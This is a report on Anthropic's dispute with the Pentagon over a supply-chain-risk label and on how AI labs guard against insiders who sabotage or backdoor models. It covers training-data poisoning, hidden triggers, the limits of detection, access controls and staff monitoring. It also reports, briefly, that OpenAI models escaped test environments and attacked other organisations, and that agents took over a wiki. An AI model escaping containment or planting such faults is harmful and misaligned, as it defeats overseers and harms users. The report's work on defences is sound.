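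The timing fits both explanations, because the department began to demand permission for all lawful uses in the autumn and the quarrel reached the newspapers in January. Hegseth's announcement is stronger evidence for Lin's view, since he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". But he also complained that it wanted a veto over military operations, which is an objection to its contract terms.

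The courts also differed on whether the department could have taken a less drastic step. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow review of every system that used Claude. It doubted that the label had done Anthropic much harm, since the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. Lin thought this growth said little about the label's harm, because her own order had been protecting the company.

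On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also renewed its complaints about retaliation and lack of notice. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Clearinghouse still listed the case as open that month.

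Unless the court reverses its ruling, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### The best case for each side

The department can have a good reason to drop Claude without believing that Anthropic would commit sabotage. Officers who plan an operation around a model need to know that it will do what they ask. They can't be sure where it will refuse, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

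There is also an argument for removing Claude from contractors' products. If the department only stopped buying from Anthropic, it could still receive Claude as part of another company's system. Government lawyers made this point to Lin, who replied that Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules seemed to deal with subcontractors. The worry is still sensible, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

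The case for Anthropic starts with the fact that it stated its limits openly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. A company planning sabotage would have done better to accept all lawful uses, keep its access to the department and say nothing about its objections.

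A supplier's public argument with a customer should make the customer more worried about sabotage only if would-be saboteurs are more likely than honest suppliers to argue in public. Suppose that one supplier in 1,000 would secretly tamper with its product, and that such suppliers are three times as likely as others to argue publicly about their contracts. After a public argument, the chance that a supplier would tamper rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If such suppliers instead argue only a third as often as others, the chance falls to about 0.03%. The department offered no evidence for either assumption. If it considers even 0.3% too high when lives are at stake, it might have to consider 0.1% too high as well, and be nearly as suspicious of every other AI company.

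On this record, the department had good reason to change suppliers but very weak grounds to fear secret tampering. Whether it could also apply a label that puts Anthropic in the same legal category as saboteurs depends mostly on the meaning of one verb.

### Labs whose staff have known moral views

Neither court decided what the government may infer from the opinions of a lab's employees. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, such opinions shouldn't be enough, because officials need a specific reason to expect a covert act by an adversary. An engineer who tampered with a military model would come much closer to meeting the statute's definition, although it isn't obvious that "adversary" includes a supplier's employee who acts from conscience.

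Section 4713 covers a lone saboteur more easily, because "any person" includes a single engineer and the majority's reading makes the engineer's reasons irrelevant. The majority upheld the designation because of what Anthropic builds into Claude and an unresolved contract dispute, so a lab whose staff merely disapprove of a customer would be in a different position. A later administration might still argue that hundreds of signatures on a protest letter make it reasonable to fear manipulation. That argument would be easier to make under the majority's ruling than under Lin's, though the majority didn't endorse it.

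Accepting the government's terms might not remove the suspicion of sabotage. The department's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments" regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that the company couldn't have avoided punishment by signing. The same reasoning would apply to a lab that agreed to all lawful uses over its staff's objections, as Google and OpenAI did.

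Managers at such a lab may be tempted to discourage open letters or avoid hiring people with strong views. This would make the company look safer without making tampering harder, and managers would know less about who objects. Lin cited a brief by 38 employees of AI companies, who feared that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it protected Anthropic but doesn't protect a private company's employees from their employer.

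A lab has a better defence if it can show who is able to change a model and who would notice. Anthropic persuaded Lin with evidence about access and testing, and didn't have to prove that its employees approved of the Pentagon. Such evidence doesn't resolve a customer's objections to the lab's open restrictions, which only the lab and the customer can settle. It is directly relevant to Michael's concern about a rogue developer, but the declarations described in Lin's order cover what happens to a model after Anthropic delivers it, and an engineer who wanted to poison Claude would do so before then.

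## What one employee could do to an AI model, and the controls that limit it

Before a lab delivers a model, its employees choose the training data, run the training and decide which version to release. An engineer could sabotage the model at any of these steps. Nobody can yet reliably find a well-hidden fault in a large finished model, so a lab depends mostly on controls that stop one person from planting a fault. These controls slow research down.

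### What the threat assessments say about insiders

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks the ways someone might secretly alter a frontier model, mainly with US government users in mind. It separates sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. An objecting engineer could do either. The first three columns below follow the paper's ranking, from easiest to hardest to carry out, and the last applies it to an engineer who wants only one customer's system to fail.

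| Attack | Effect on the model | How hard it is to detect | Could it affect only one customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | Less capable, slower or less reliable | Fairly easy, with standard tests | Only if that customer has its own version |
| Political bias | Slanted answers everywhere | Easy, by asking many political questions | Only if that customer has its own version |
| Basic backdoor | Misbehaves only under a chosen condition | Hard | Possibly, if the condition never arises elsewhere |
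| Secret loyalty | Pursues someone's interests on its own initiative | Hardest | Unclear, since current models probably can't do this |

The access someone needs to tamper with training data depends on the stage of training. Much of the data for the first stage is public, so an outsider can plant material in it but can't control whether the lab selects it. Later training uses mostly private data, which only an insider can alter. Banerjee and Aarne think labs probably screen this private data less carefully because they expect attackers to come from outside.

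Banerjee and Aarne judge insider attacks "moderately likely", without giving a probability. They give terrorist organisations the same rating and nation-states a higher one. Insiders have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak, but they risk prison. The one real attack Banerjee and Aarne describe came from an outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on.

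The rating also groups together people as different as foreign recruits, employees with grievances, ideologically motivated staff and chief executives who can override their own company's controls. Its reasoning fits moral objectors least well, because the threat of prison does little to deter someone who has already accepted that risk. The law is also less settled than the rating implies. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when no foreign government is involved, but they know of no case that has tested it against an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

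An objector's aim is also harder to achieve than general damage. Making a shared model worse would harm hospitals as well as the surveillance agency, and standard tests would probably reveal it. A fault that appears only in surveillance work would suit the objector better, but it takes more skill. The objector also can't be sure where else the fault will appear, and can hardly ask colleagues to check. For example, a charity tracing missing people may give the model messages much like those the agency collects, which could trigger the same fault.

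An engineer who objects to a contract might notice a fault and leave it in place, or might slow the project down. These are two of the most likely responses, but the ranking includes neither. Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks that slow development through faults in the training equipment, though they consider such attacks plausible.

A second assessment, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), divides insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. It suggests that labs report on their vetting and on security violations as evidence about motive. An otherwise contented engineer who objects to one contract would look harmless on both. Opportunity is easier to measure, because a lab doesn't need to know what people think to count how many of them can change each part of a model.

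### Why a model is harder to check than ordinary software

When a programmer changes ordinary software, a colleague can compare the old lines with the new ones and ask what each change is for. A reviewer can't check retrained weights this way and has to look at the training data instead, which may run to trillions of words.

Automatic filters help, but they would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. If an attacker planted 250,000 such documents, a tiny share of a collection of billions, a filter that catches 99.9% of them would still miss 250 on average. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly what the attack was.

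Training that nobody has tampered with can also produce hidden faults. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass. TrojAI, a US government research programme on planted behaviour, calls such accidental weaknesses "natural trojans", and an attacker can sometimes exploit them as if they had been planted. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says that natural trojans make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

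This makes it difficult to accuse anyone. Suppose natural trojans are twenty times as common as planted ones and a detector finds both equally well. Only one alarm in 21 would then come from a planted trojan. The lab should repair the fault in either case, but if it treats every alarm as sabotage, it will mostly investigate innocent engineers.

A fault in a model's weights can reach every customer who uses that model. It can also spread to later models, because labs increasingly use one model to write training data for the next or to judge its answers. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of this work could compound over several generations of models.

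### What TrojAI found about detection

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began the TrojAI program in 2020. It wanted to know whether an inspector could find a backdoor, which it calls a trojan, in a finished model without seeing how the model was trained. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and separate government-funded teams tested them on models kept secret for the tests.

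Two methods emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has other models to compare them with, but in large models the traces are too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that triggers it. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions.

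Neither method solves the problem for the models that frontier labs sell. The trigger in a language model may be an idea or the course of a conversation, so there are far too many possible triggers to search. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Removing a trojan is also an unsolved problem, because a repair may damage the model's normal performance or leave part of the trojan behind.

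Banerjee and Aarne are more hopeful, writing that inspectors who can examine a model's internal workings often find backdoors that ordinary questioning misses. TrojAI's results are a reason to doubt this for the largest models, but its inspectors had an especially hard task because they had to judge a model as a buyer would, without seeing its training. A lab has its own data, records of who changed what, and copies of the model from earlier in training, so it can look for the cause of a fault as well as the fault.

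In the Pentagon's court case, Judge Lin accepted that existing tests would find a planted fault, partly because the Department of War offered no evidence to the contrary. IARPA's report would have given the department's lawyers evidence to cite, and it was completed in January 2026, more than a month before the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But it wouldn't have helped them single out Anthropic, because the weakness it describes affects every supplier of large language models.

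### Fewer people with access, and two for each change

The simplest control is least access, or giving people only the access their current work requires. In 2024 the research organisation RAND recommended reducing the number of people who can reach sensitive systems, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) repeats that advice. RAND was mainly concerned with stolen weights. A lab worried about sabotage also has to check who can change the data, the training code, the model's instructions and the released copy, because someone who can't download the weights may still be able to alter what the next model learns.

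Limiting employees to the access their jobs require would have stopped Wang, the engineer who deleted another department's files in Beijing, because he didn't need access to them. It wouldn't stop people whose jobs do require the access. The two trainees who damaged fuel at the Surry nuclear plant, for example, had permission to enter its vital areas alone.

For those people, a lab needs two-person control. Rules for US nuclear weapons require two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other. Banerjee and Aarne similarly recommend that more than one person at an AI lab approve changes to training data, updates to data filters and the release of a new model.

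The rule fails if the second person is an accomplice. Two men carried out the sabotage at Surry, so a requirement for two people might not have stopped them. Suppose two engineers in a group of 100 would help each other sabotage a project. If one of them can choose who approves the change, the rule offers no protection. If software picks the reviewer at random from the other 99, the chance that it picks the accomplice is about 1%.

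Reviewers who are tired or too deferential are probably a more common problem than reviewers who are accomplices. Few people will question a respected colleague's set of 50,000 training examples, and nobody can read them all in a morning. A reviewer can do more by checking a random sample, asking where the data came from and requiring a test of the model before and after the change. The system also has to enforce the review requirement. At xAI, someone evaded an existing review process and changed Grok's instructions.

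Two-person control applies only when an engineer submits a change, so it doesn't help if an engineer sees a fault and says nothing. A second engineer who works on the same system, rather than only approving changes to it, is more likely to notice the fault.

### Records that show who changed what

A lab can calculate a short fingerprint, or hash, from the file of a model's weights. If anyone alters the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches. The lab can sign the fingerprint of the version it tested, and the customer can check that the delivered copy is the same. This is a strong defence against someone secretly swapping the model between testing and release.

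Fingerprint checks are much weaker during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no correct fingerprint to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest logging every change to the data and saving the model's state at each step, but they concede that saving every state would need an enormous amount of storage. Auditors also can't simply repeat the training and compare the results, because the same data and code usually produce slightly different weights each time.

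A signature also shows only who approved a file. Brandon Nozaki Miller was the legitimate maintainer of node-ipc, so his destructive version could have carried a valid signature. Records are more useful after the event, when investigators can use them to trace which data an engineer added and which later models learned from it. If the lab can't remove the fault, it can restart from a saved earlier copy. Records may deter an engineer who hopes to remain anonymous, but not one who intends to confess.

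The engineer under suspicion must not be able to edit the log. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that lets people add entries but never change or delete them.

### Testing by people who didn't build the model

Independent testing is the only one of these controls that can catch omissions as well as deliberate changes, because testers examine the model's behavior rather than employees' actions. But a model can do well on general tests of mathematics and programming and still fail at sorting intercepted messages, so the customer needs tests that are based on its own work and that the model's developers haven't seen.

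The tests also have to be large. Suppose the surveillance model should sort 90% of messages correctly. On a test of 400 messages, chance alone can move the score by about three percentage points in either direction, so a model that had lost two points would often pass. With 10,000 messages the margin is about 0.6 points, and the two-point loss would be clear. Even then, the customer couldn't tell from the score whether an engineer had sabotaged the model or the latest training had gone badly.

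A backdoor is harder to find because testers may never create the condition that triggers it. Labs can at least test the filters on their training data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples to see whether the filters catch them. If the filters miss them, somebody may have weakened the filters.

Governments have begun to test models before release, but mostly for dangerous capabilities rather than sabotage. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the US government up to 30 days with a new model. In November two members of Congress introduced a bill to make such reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. One of the sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The reviews would examine whether a model could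 help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A sabotaged model could pass easily, since being less capable would count in its favour.

After a model's release, customers can log what it does, restrict it to narrow tasks and have people review important decisions. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy from several developers and use one company's model to check another's, because a saboteur at one lab would be unlikely to sabotage both models. On classified networks the customer has to do this monitoring itself, because the lab can't see how anyone is using its model.

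### Separate teams and versions for government work

A lab can assign government work to a separate team and give the government its own version of the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Engineers outside the team then can't alter that version, and a fault planted in it doesn't reach other customers, such as hospitals or schools. The lab can also staff the team with people who are willing to work for the government.

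Giving the surveillance agency a separate version of the model also makes sabotage on moral grounds easier, because an objector can target the agency alone and far fewer users are there to notice a fault. With one shared model, an objector can't easily harm the agency without harming everyone else, and millions of users may notice that something is wrong. The team that works on the separate version therefore needs stricter two-person control than the rest of the company, even though its members have clearances.

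The separation is also rarely complete, because a government version usually starts from the same weights as the commercial one. An engineer who has never worked on the contract may still have influenced the government model. Banerjee and Aarne add that dividing knowledge between teams lowers productivity and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

### Removing access when people leave or move

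Most of the saboteurs in the Secret Service study attacked after leaving their jobs, and closing their accounts promptly would have stopped some of them. A lab should also remove access promptly when people change teams, because an engineer who moves off a contract on principle no longer needs access to it. The lab also has to find shared passwords, automated programs that run under the person's name, and outside code the person still controls, as Chef discovered when Seth Vargo withdrew his code.

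Closing an account doesn't undo earlier tampering, so a lab should also have someone else check the recent work of every departing engineer who could change a model. If it checks only those who complained about a customer, others will learn not to complain.

### What the labs say about their own staff

The labs' published security plans are mostly about theft. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said that two people had to authorise access to model weights. However, its policy at the time did not require the new measures to stop sophisticated insiders. Delaney and colleagues consider insider threats a gap in current safety practice and recommend that developers report more about them.

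OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says safeguards should be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external", which covers insiders at least in principle. Other passages that Delaney and colleagues cite concern threats from AI systems rather than employees. Anthropic's February 2026 policy lists sabotage by AI systems inside the company as a threat, and Google DeepMind's framework describes protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Some of these protections, such as logging and restricted permissions, would also limit a human saboteur, but a lab that designs them for AI systems may exempt its senior engineers.

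California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but they set no minimum standard, which leaves labs considerable freedom. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific and requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well these controls work. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs send details of their insider controls to regulators in confidence, because a public account could help a saboteur. This is sensible, but customers and employees then have to trust the regulator to read the details critically.

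### Code access at OpenAI and the senators' demands

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single collection, and anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to five people familiar with the company's practices cited in a Reuters report that NDTV published in November 2026. Reuters also reported that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

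OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict controls, and that the shared collection doesn't contain model weights. The complaint was also only about reading code, and an engineer who can read another team's work may still need approval to change it. But wide reading access helps an insider learn which checks exist, and the collection's size offers less protection now that AI agents can search it. Wide access also helps outsiders who get into an employee's account. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared code.

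Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work. The company says it now reviews them regularly.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has been the most persistent in Washington in asking about insiders. In March 2026 he asked a Pentagon committee to investigate what sabotage of frontier models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). In April he and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies to ask how each vets its staff, how many people have privileged access to weights and how many of those are Chinese nationals. The letter appears in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial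 Intelligence Sector* (2026).

On 7 October Banks wrote to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director. He called insider threats at frontier companies "a direct risk to military operations" and warned that an insider could reveal military uses of AI, steal model weights or insert backdoors into defence systems. IANS reports that he wanted the Pentagon to find out what the companies consider most sensitive, who has access to it and where their security falls short. The letter cited the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing secrets, but it cited no case of sabotage and no new incident at the Pentagon's suppliers.

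Banks is mainly worried about China, and some of his questions would miss a moral objector. A count of Chinese nationals, for example, would not include an American engineer with no foreign ties who hates a surveillance contract. The question of how many people have privileged access is more useful because it applies whatever their nationality or motive.

A bill that Banks introduced with the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand on 29 September comes closer to what is needed against sabotage on moral grounds. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that these companies would have to describe their vetting, access controls and protection against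 tampering, and confirm the information every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected material sabotage or manipulation, within 72 hours if it posed an acute risk to national security.

The bill also calls for voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a House amendment that proposed similar guidance. Congress had already told the Pentagon, in section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, to develop a security framework for AI systems that covers workforce risks and tampering (GovWin IQ, *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*).

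Compulsory reports would begin to fill the gap in the evidence, since employers have often dealt with insider attacks privately. But a company can report only what it detects, so a 72-hour deadline is of little use for a fault that nobody notices for a year.

### The cost in research speed

Security competes with research for the same engineers. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Banerjee and Aarne agree that many of the measures they recommend cause enough friction to keep companies from adopting them.

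How much time these controls take depends heavily on where a lab applies them. Suppose 300 researchers each start four training experiments a week, and a colleague spends 15 minutes approving each one. That takes 300 hours a week, the work of seven or eight people, or about 2.5% of the research staff. Waiting for approval would probably slow research more. If each experiment waited half a day, researchers would have to plan around the queue, and some would look for ways to avoid it.

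If 5% of the experiments feed into a model that customers will use, and the lab requires approval only for those, the reviews take 15 hours a week. That costs much less than retraining a spoiled model. The remaining experiments would be easier to sabotage, and false results from them could mislead the lab about what to build next. A lab can limit that risk by having a second team repeat an experiment before using its result in a model for customers.

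## How employers monitor, hear and reassign staff who object

Two-person control works without anyone knowing what an engineer thinks of a customer, but many employers also want to know what their staff think. They can watch staff for signs of trouble or give them a safe way to object. Watching staff can discourage them from objecting, because people who feel watched are less likely to speak up.

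### Vetting and monitoring

In October 2011 President Barack Obama ordered every federal agency with access to classified information to set up an insider-threat programme. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) include his order and the policy that followed it. Agencies must monitor activity on their classified networks, review staff security records and train employees to report threats. They must also let analysts combine information from different offices, including human resources. In his covering memorandum, Obama listed the dangers as espionage, violence and unauthorised disclosure, but did not mention employees who sabotage their agency's own tools.

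These rules apply to AI labs that do classified work. Contractors with cleared staff must run insider-threat programmes consistent with the government's, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). Monitoring is compulsory on classified systems and on unclassified ones that hold information about weapons or military operations. An engineer who fine-tunes a surveillance model on a classified network can therefore expect the work to be logged. The rules may not cover a colleague who prepares training data for the commercial model on which the surveillance model is based.

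Nuclear employers look more closely at the individual. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) issued an insider-threat policy under Obama's order, which mainly concerns classified information. The Department of Energy goes further with its Human Reliability Program, which covers people with access to nuclear weapons or the material to make them. These workers have a medical assessment, a supervisor's review and a security review every year, and take random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor with a concern can take someone off the work immediately, before anyone decides whether the person is unreliable.

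A lab could usefully copy that last rule, because it lets managers remove access without accusing anyone. The yearly checks screen mainly for illness, addiction and dishonesty, so they would be less useful against a moral objector.

Some companies now sell software that looks for discontent in what employees write. MeriTalk describes a product from General Dynamics Information Technology and Everfox that analyses emails and chats for signs that the writer is disgruntled. It is based on the critical path, the model of how a troubled employee moves towards an attack. One of the companies' experts suggested that even a document on someone's desktop could be a valuable source. Everfox's adviser said the ideal outcome was to get people help and return them to work. These claims come from the sellers, who give no error rates.

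In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) considered AI monitoring at nuclear sites. They think it could work around the clock and find patterns that people miss, but they warn that it could threaten privacy and fairness and that data is scarce. Data would be even scarcer for a lab worried about moral saboteurs, because developers normally train a detector on known examples and there appears to be no confirmed example from a frontier lab.

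### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom would sabotage a model. A monitoring tool flags 80% of would-be saboteurs and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. On average, it flags 1.6 would-be saboteurs and about 100 innocent people (2% of 4,998), so only about 1 in 64 flags is correct (1.6/101.6).

Most of the alarms are false because innocent staff outnumber saboteurs by about 2,500 to one. Still, a flagged employee is about forty times as likely to be a saboteur as someone picked at random. That could justify asking a second engineer to check the employee's recent changes to the model, but it is far too weak a reason to suspend anyone.

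The lab could set the tool to flag fewer people, but it would then miss more saboteurs. The US National Academy of Sciences illustrated this in its 2003 review of polygraph tests with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest employees. If examiners set it to fail only about 40 honest employees, it would catch two spies.

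In August 2026 the Pentagon polygraphed about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff to look for leakers after press reports about the Iran war, according to Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, an essay by a former CIA officer. Salon's *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026) points out that polygraphs wrongly flag up to 20% of truthful people, so the search could implicate about ten innocent officials for one person's leak. If the test catches 80% of liars, about one in 13 people flagged would be the leaker.

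The Pentagon gets a better result than the lab, with a much worse test, because it knew a leak had taken place and had narrowed the search to 50 people. The lab is scanning thousands of people for something that nobody has done yet. Monitoring is therefore more useful after a lab finds a fault. If records show that only six people could have caused it, the lab can look closely at those six.

### When the warning sign is lawful dissent

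A false-alarm rate of 2% can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 staff have criticised a military contract in company chats, and the tool mistakes a quarter of them for disgruntled employees while wrongly flagging nobody else. It still flags 100 innocent people, or 2% of staff, but all of them are critics of the contract.

Staff would soon notice who was losing access or promotions. Honest critics would become more careful about what they wrote, and anyone planning sabotage would have the strongest reason to write nothing. If the tool's detection rate fell from 80% to 20% while it still flagged 100 innocent people, only about one flag in 250 would be correct. Managers would also hear fewer of the complaints that might have warned them about a bad contract.

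Obama's order is meant to protect some dissent by barring insider-threat programmes from trying to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The National Insider Threat Task Force also recommends that officials responsible for protecting whistleblowers help design each agency's programme. But the order gives employees no right they can enforce in court, and Senator Chuck Grassley worried that agencies would use the programme to crack down on whistleblowers. The exemption is also narrow, and doesn't cover an engineer who tells colleagues that a lawful contract is immoral.

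A lab can adopt a stricter rule of its own and keep petitions, complaints and political opinions out of its monitoring data. It would lose little, because signing a protest letter is a poor predictor of who might tamper with a model. An unexplained change to the training data deserves attention whoever made it.

### Carnegie Mellon's research on supportive employers

Trent (2026), in *Insider Risk Programs Are Mostly About Monitoring, Not Culture*, complains that most insider-risk programmes focus on detecting employees who pose a risk and rarely examine working conditions, such as whether people who raise concerns are ignored or face retaliation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had already tried to measure whether better conditions reduce insider attacks.

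*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) began with three cases of deliberate harm by disgruntled insiders. The researchers rated each insider from −2 to +2 on interest in the job, ties with colleagues and perceived organisational support. The last is how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, interest in the job in two, and ties with colleagues in only one.

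Three cases can't establish a pattern, so the researchers followed them with a survey in August 2016. They asked people who worked on insider threats to describe their own organisations, because they couldn't expect saboteurs to confess. Each respondent estimated how often staff committed computer-related theft and sabotage, and how supported staff felt. The researchers received 25 replies and could use 23, each from a different organisation.

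Organisations that scored one point higher for support on a five-point scale scored, on average, 1.04 points lower for misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). For fairness in pay, decisions and personal treatment, the corresponding drop was 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.78). These figures are differences in ratings, not numbers of incidents.

The survey is weak evidence that support prevents sabotage. Only 22% of the usable replies were complete, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. They found respondents through a professional network and acknowledge that the result may not apply to other organisations. They also acknowledge that it doesn't show cause and effect. For example, an employer that has just suffered a theft may impose strict rules, which make staff feel less supported. The same person supplied both ratings for each organisation, so a respondent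 who was unhappy with the employer might have exaggerated both problems.

Moore and colleagues then simulated an organisation of about 1,000 people. In the model, satisfied employees can become dissatisfied, then disgruntled, and 0.2% of disgruntled employees attack each year. With about 150 disgruntled employees at any time, that gives 0.3 attacks a year, or six in twenty years. If employees become dissatisfied half as quickly and recover 50% faster, attacks fall by half.

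The model produces this result because it assumes that all attackers were disgruntled before they attacked. Better pay and kinder supervisors might prevent much ordinary sabotage but have no effect on an engineer who is happy at work and objects to one customer.

A later article from the same programme, *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, repeats the survey's finding without these limits and calls the accumulated evidence sufficient for employers to act on. Some of that evidence comes from a larger body of psychological research on ordinary misconduct at work. The article also describes a follow-up survey in which insider-risk staff worried that too much control would infringe colleagues' rights, reduce trust and drive away good people. *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018) similarly recommends combining controls with support, and warns that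 misconduct may recur if an employer ignores the bad management behind it.

The article recommends pairing penalties for breaking rules with a confidential way to lodge a grievance, which suits moral objectors better than general kindness does. An employer can do this cheaply, and the case for it doesn't depend on the survey's result being right.

### Whether anyone answers a concern

The clearest recent test of how a frontier lab responds to internal warnings concerned safety rather than a customer. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (New York Times, 29 September 2026) that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to be done as fast as possible so that the models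 could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented this. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters had seen the messages. According to Frenkel and colleagues, workers had asked other safety questions over several months and said the company dismissed them or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

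The two employees had a channel for their warning and reached the right people, but the executives who answered them also wanted to release the models on time. A better system would send such a warning to someone who isn't responsible for the release date, can delay the release and must reply in writing by a fixed day.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff who were already worried about security before ChatGPT came out went to OpenAI's leaders and its board, and that some came away thinking managers cared more about keeping up with competitors.

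Staff had more influence after the attacks became public. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. The company can evidently act on a warning from its staff, although here it did so only after a public disaster.

When internal warnings fail, some employees talk to the press. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its AI agents had taken over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after a Reuters story in which unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. The leaks embarrassed the company but did not damage its systems, and they gave the public accurate information.

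A channel for safety warnings may not help an employee who objects to a customer. Alexander Turner's emails to Google executives about government contracts, for example, went unanswered. A lab that wants to hear such objections has to say that its channel covers them and name someone who can change or refuse a contract. Otherwise employees will reasonably conclude that speaking up is unlikely to work, which makes sabotage more attractive in the formal models.

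### The right to decline a project

A lab can also let employees refuse particular work without having to persuade management that they are right. In October 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the company's military contracts and said Microsoft would support employees who wanted to move to other work. No frontier lab appears to have published a formal right to decline a project. Google's engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018 relied on their managers' willingness to negotiate.

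Some medical staff have had a legal right to refuse work they object to for decades. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets people with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in abortions, unless the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In the United States, the Church Amendments, which Congress began passing in 1973, bar many institutions that receive federal health money from punishing staff who refuse to take part on moral or religious grounds. They also protect staff who do perform abortions. A lab would likewise need to protect both engineers who refuse a military project and those who accept one, because those who accept may face hostility from colleagues.

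The hardest part of a right to refuse is deciding what counts as taking part. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who supervised a labour ward and argued that the British law also let them refuse to delegate, supervise and support abortion work. The court held that the right covers hands-on participation but not managerial tasks. A lab would have to draw a similar line. An engineer who fine-tunes a model on intercepted messages is clearly taking part in surveillance, but one who improves the general model on which the agency's version is based has a much weaker claim, since a right that broad would let an objector refuse most of the company's work.

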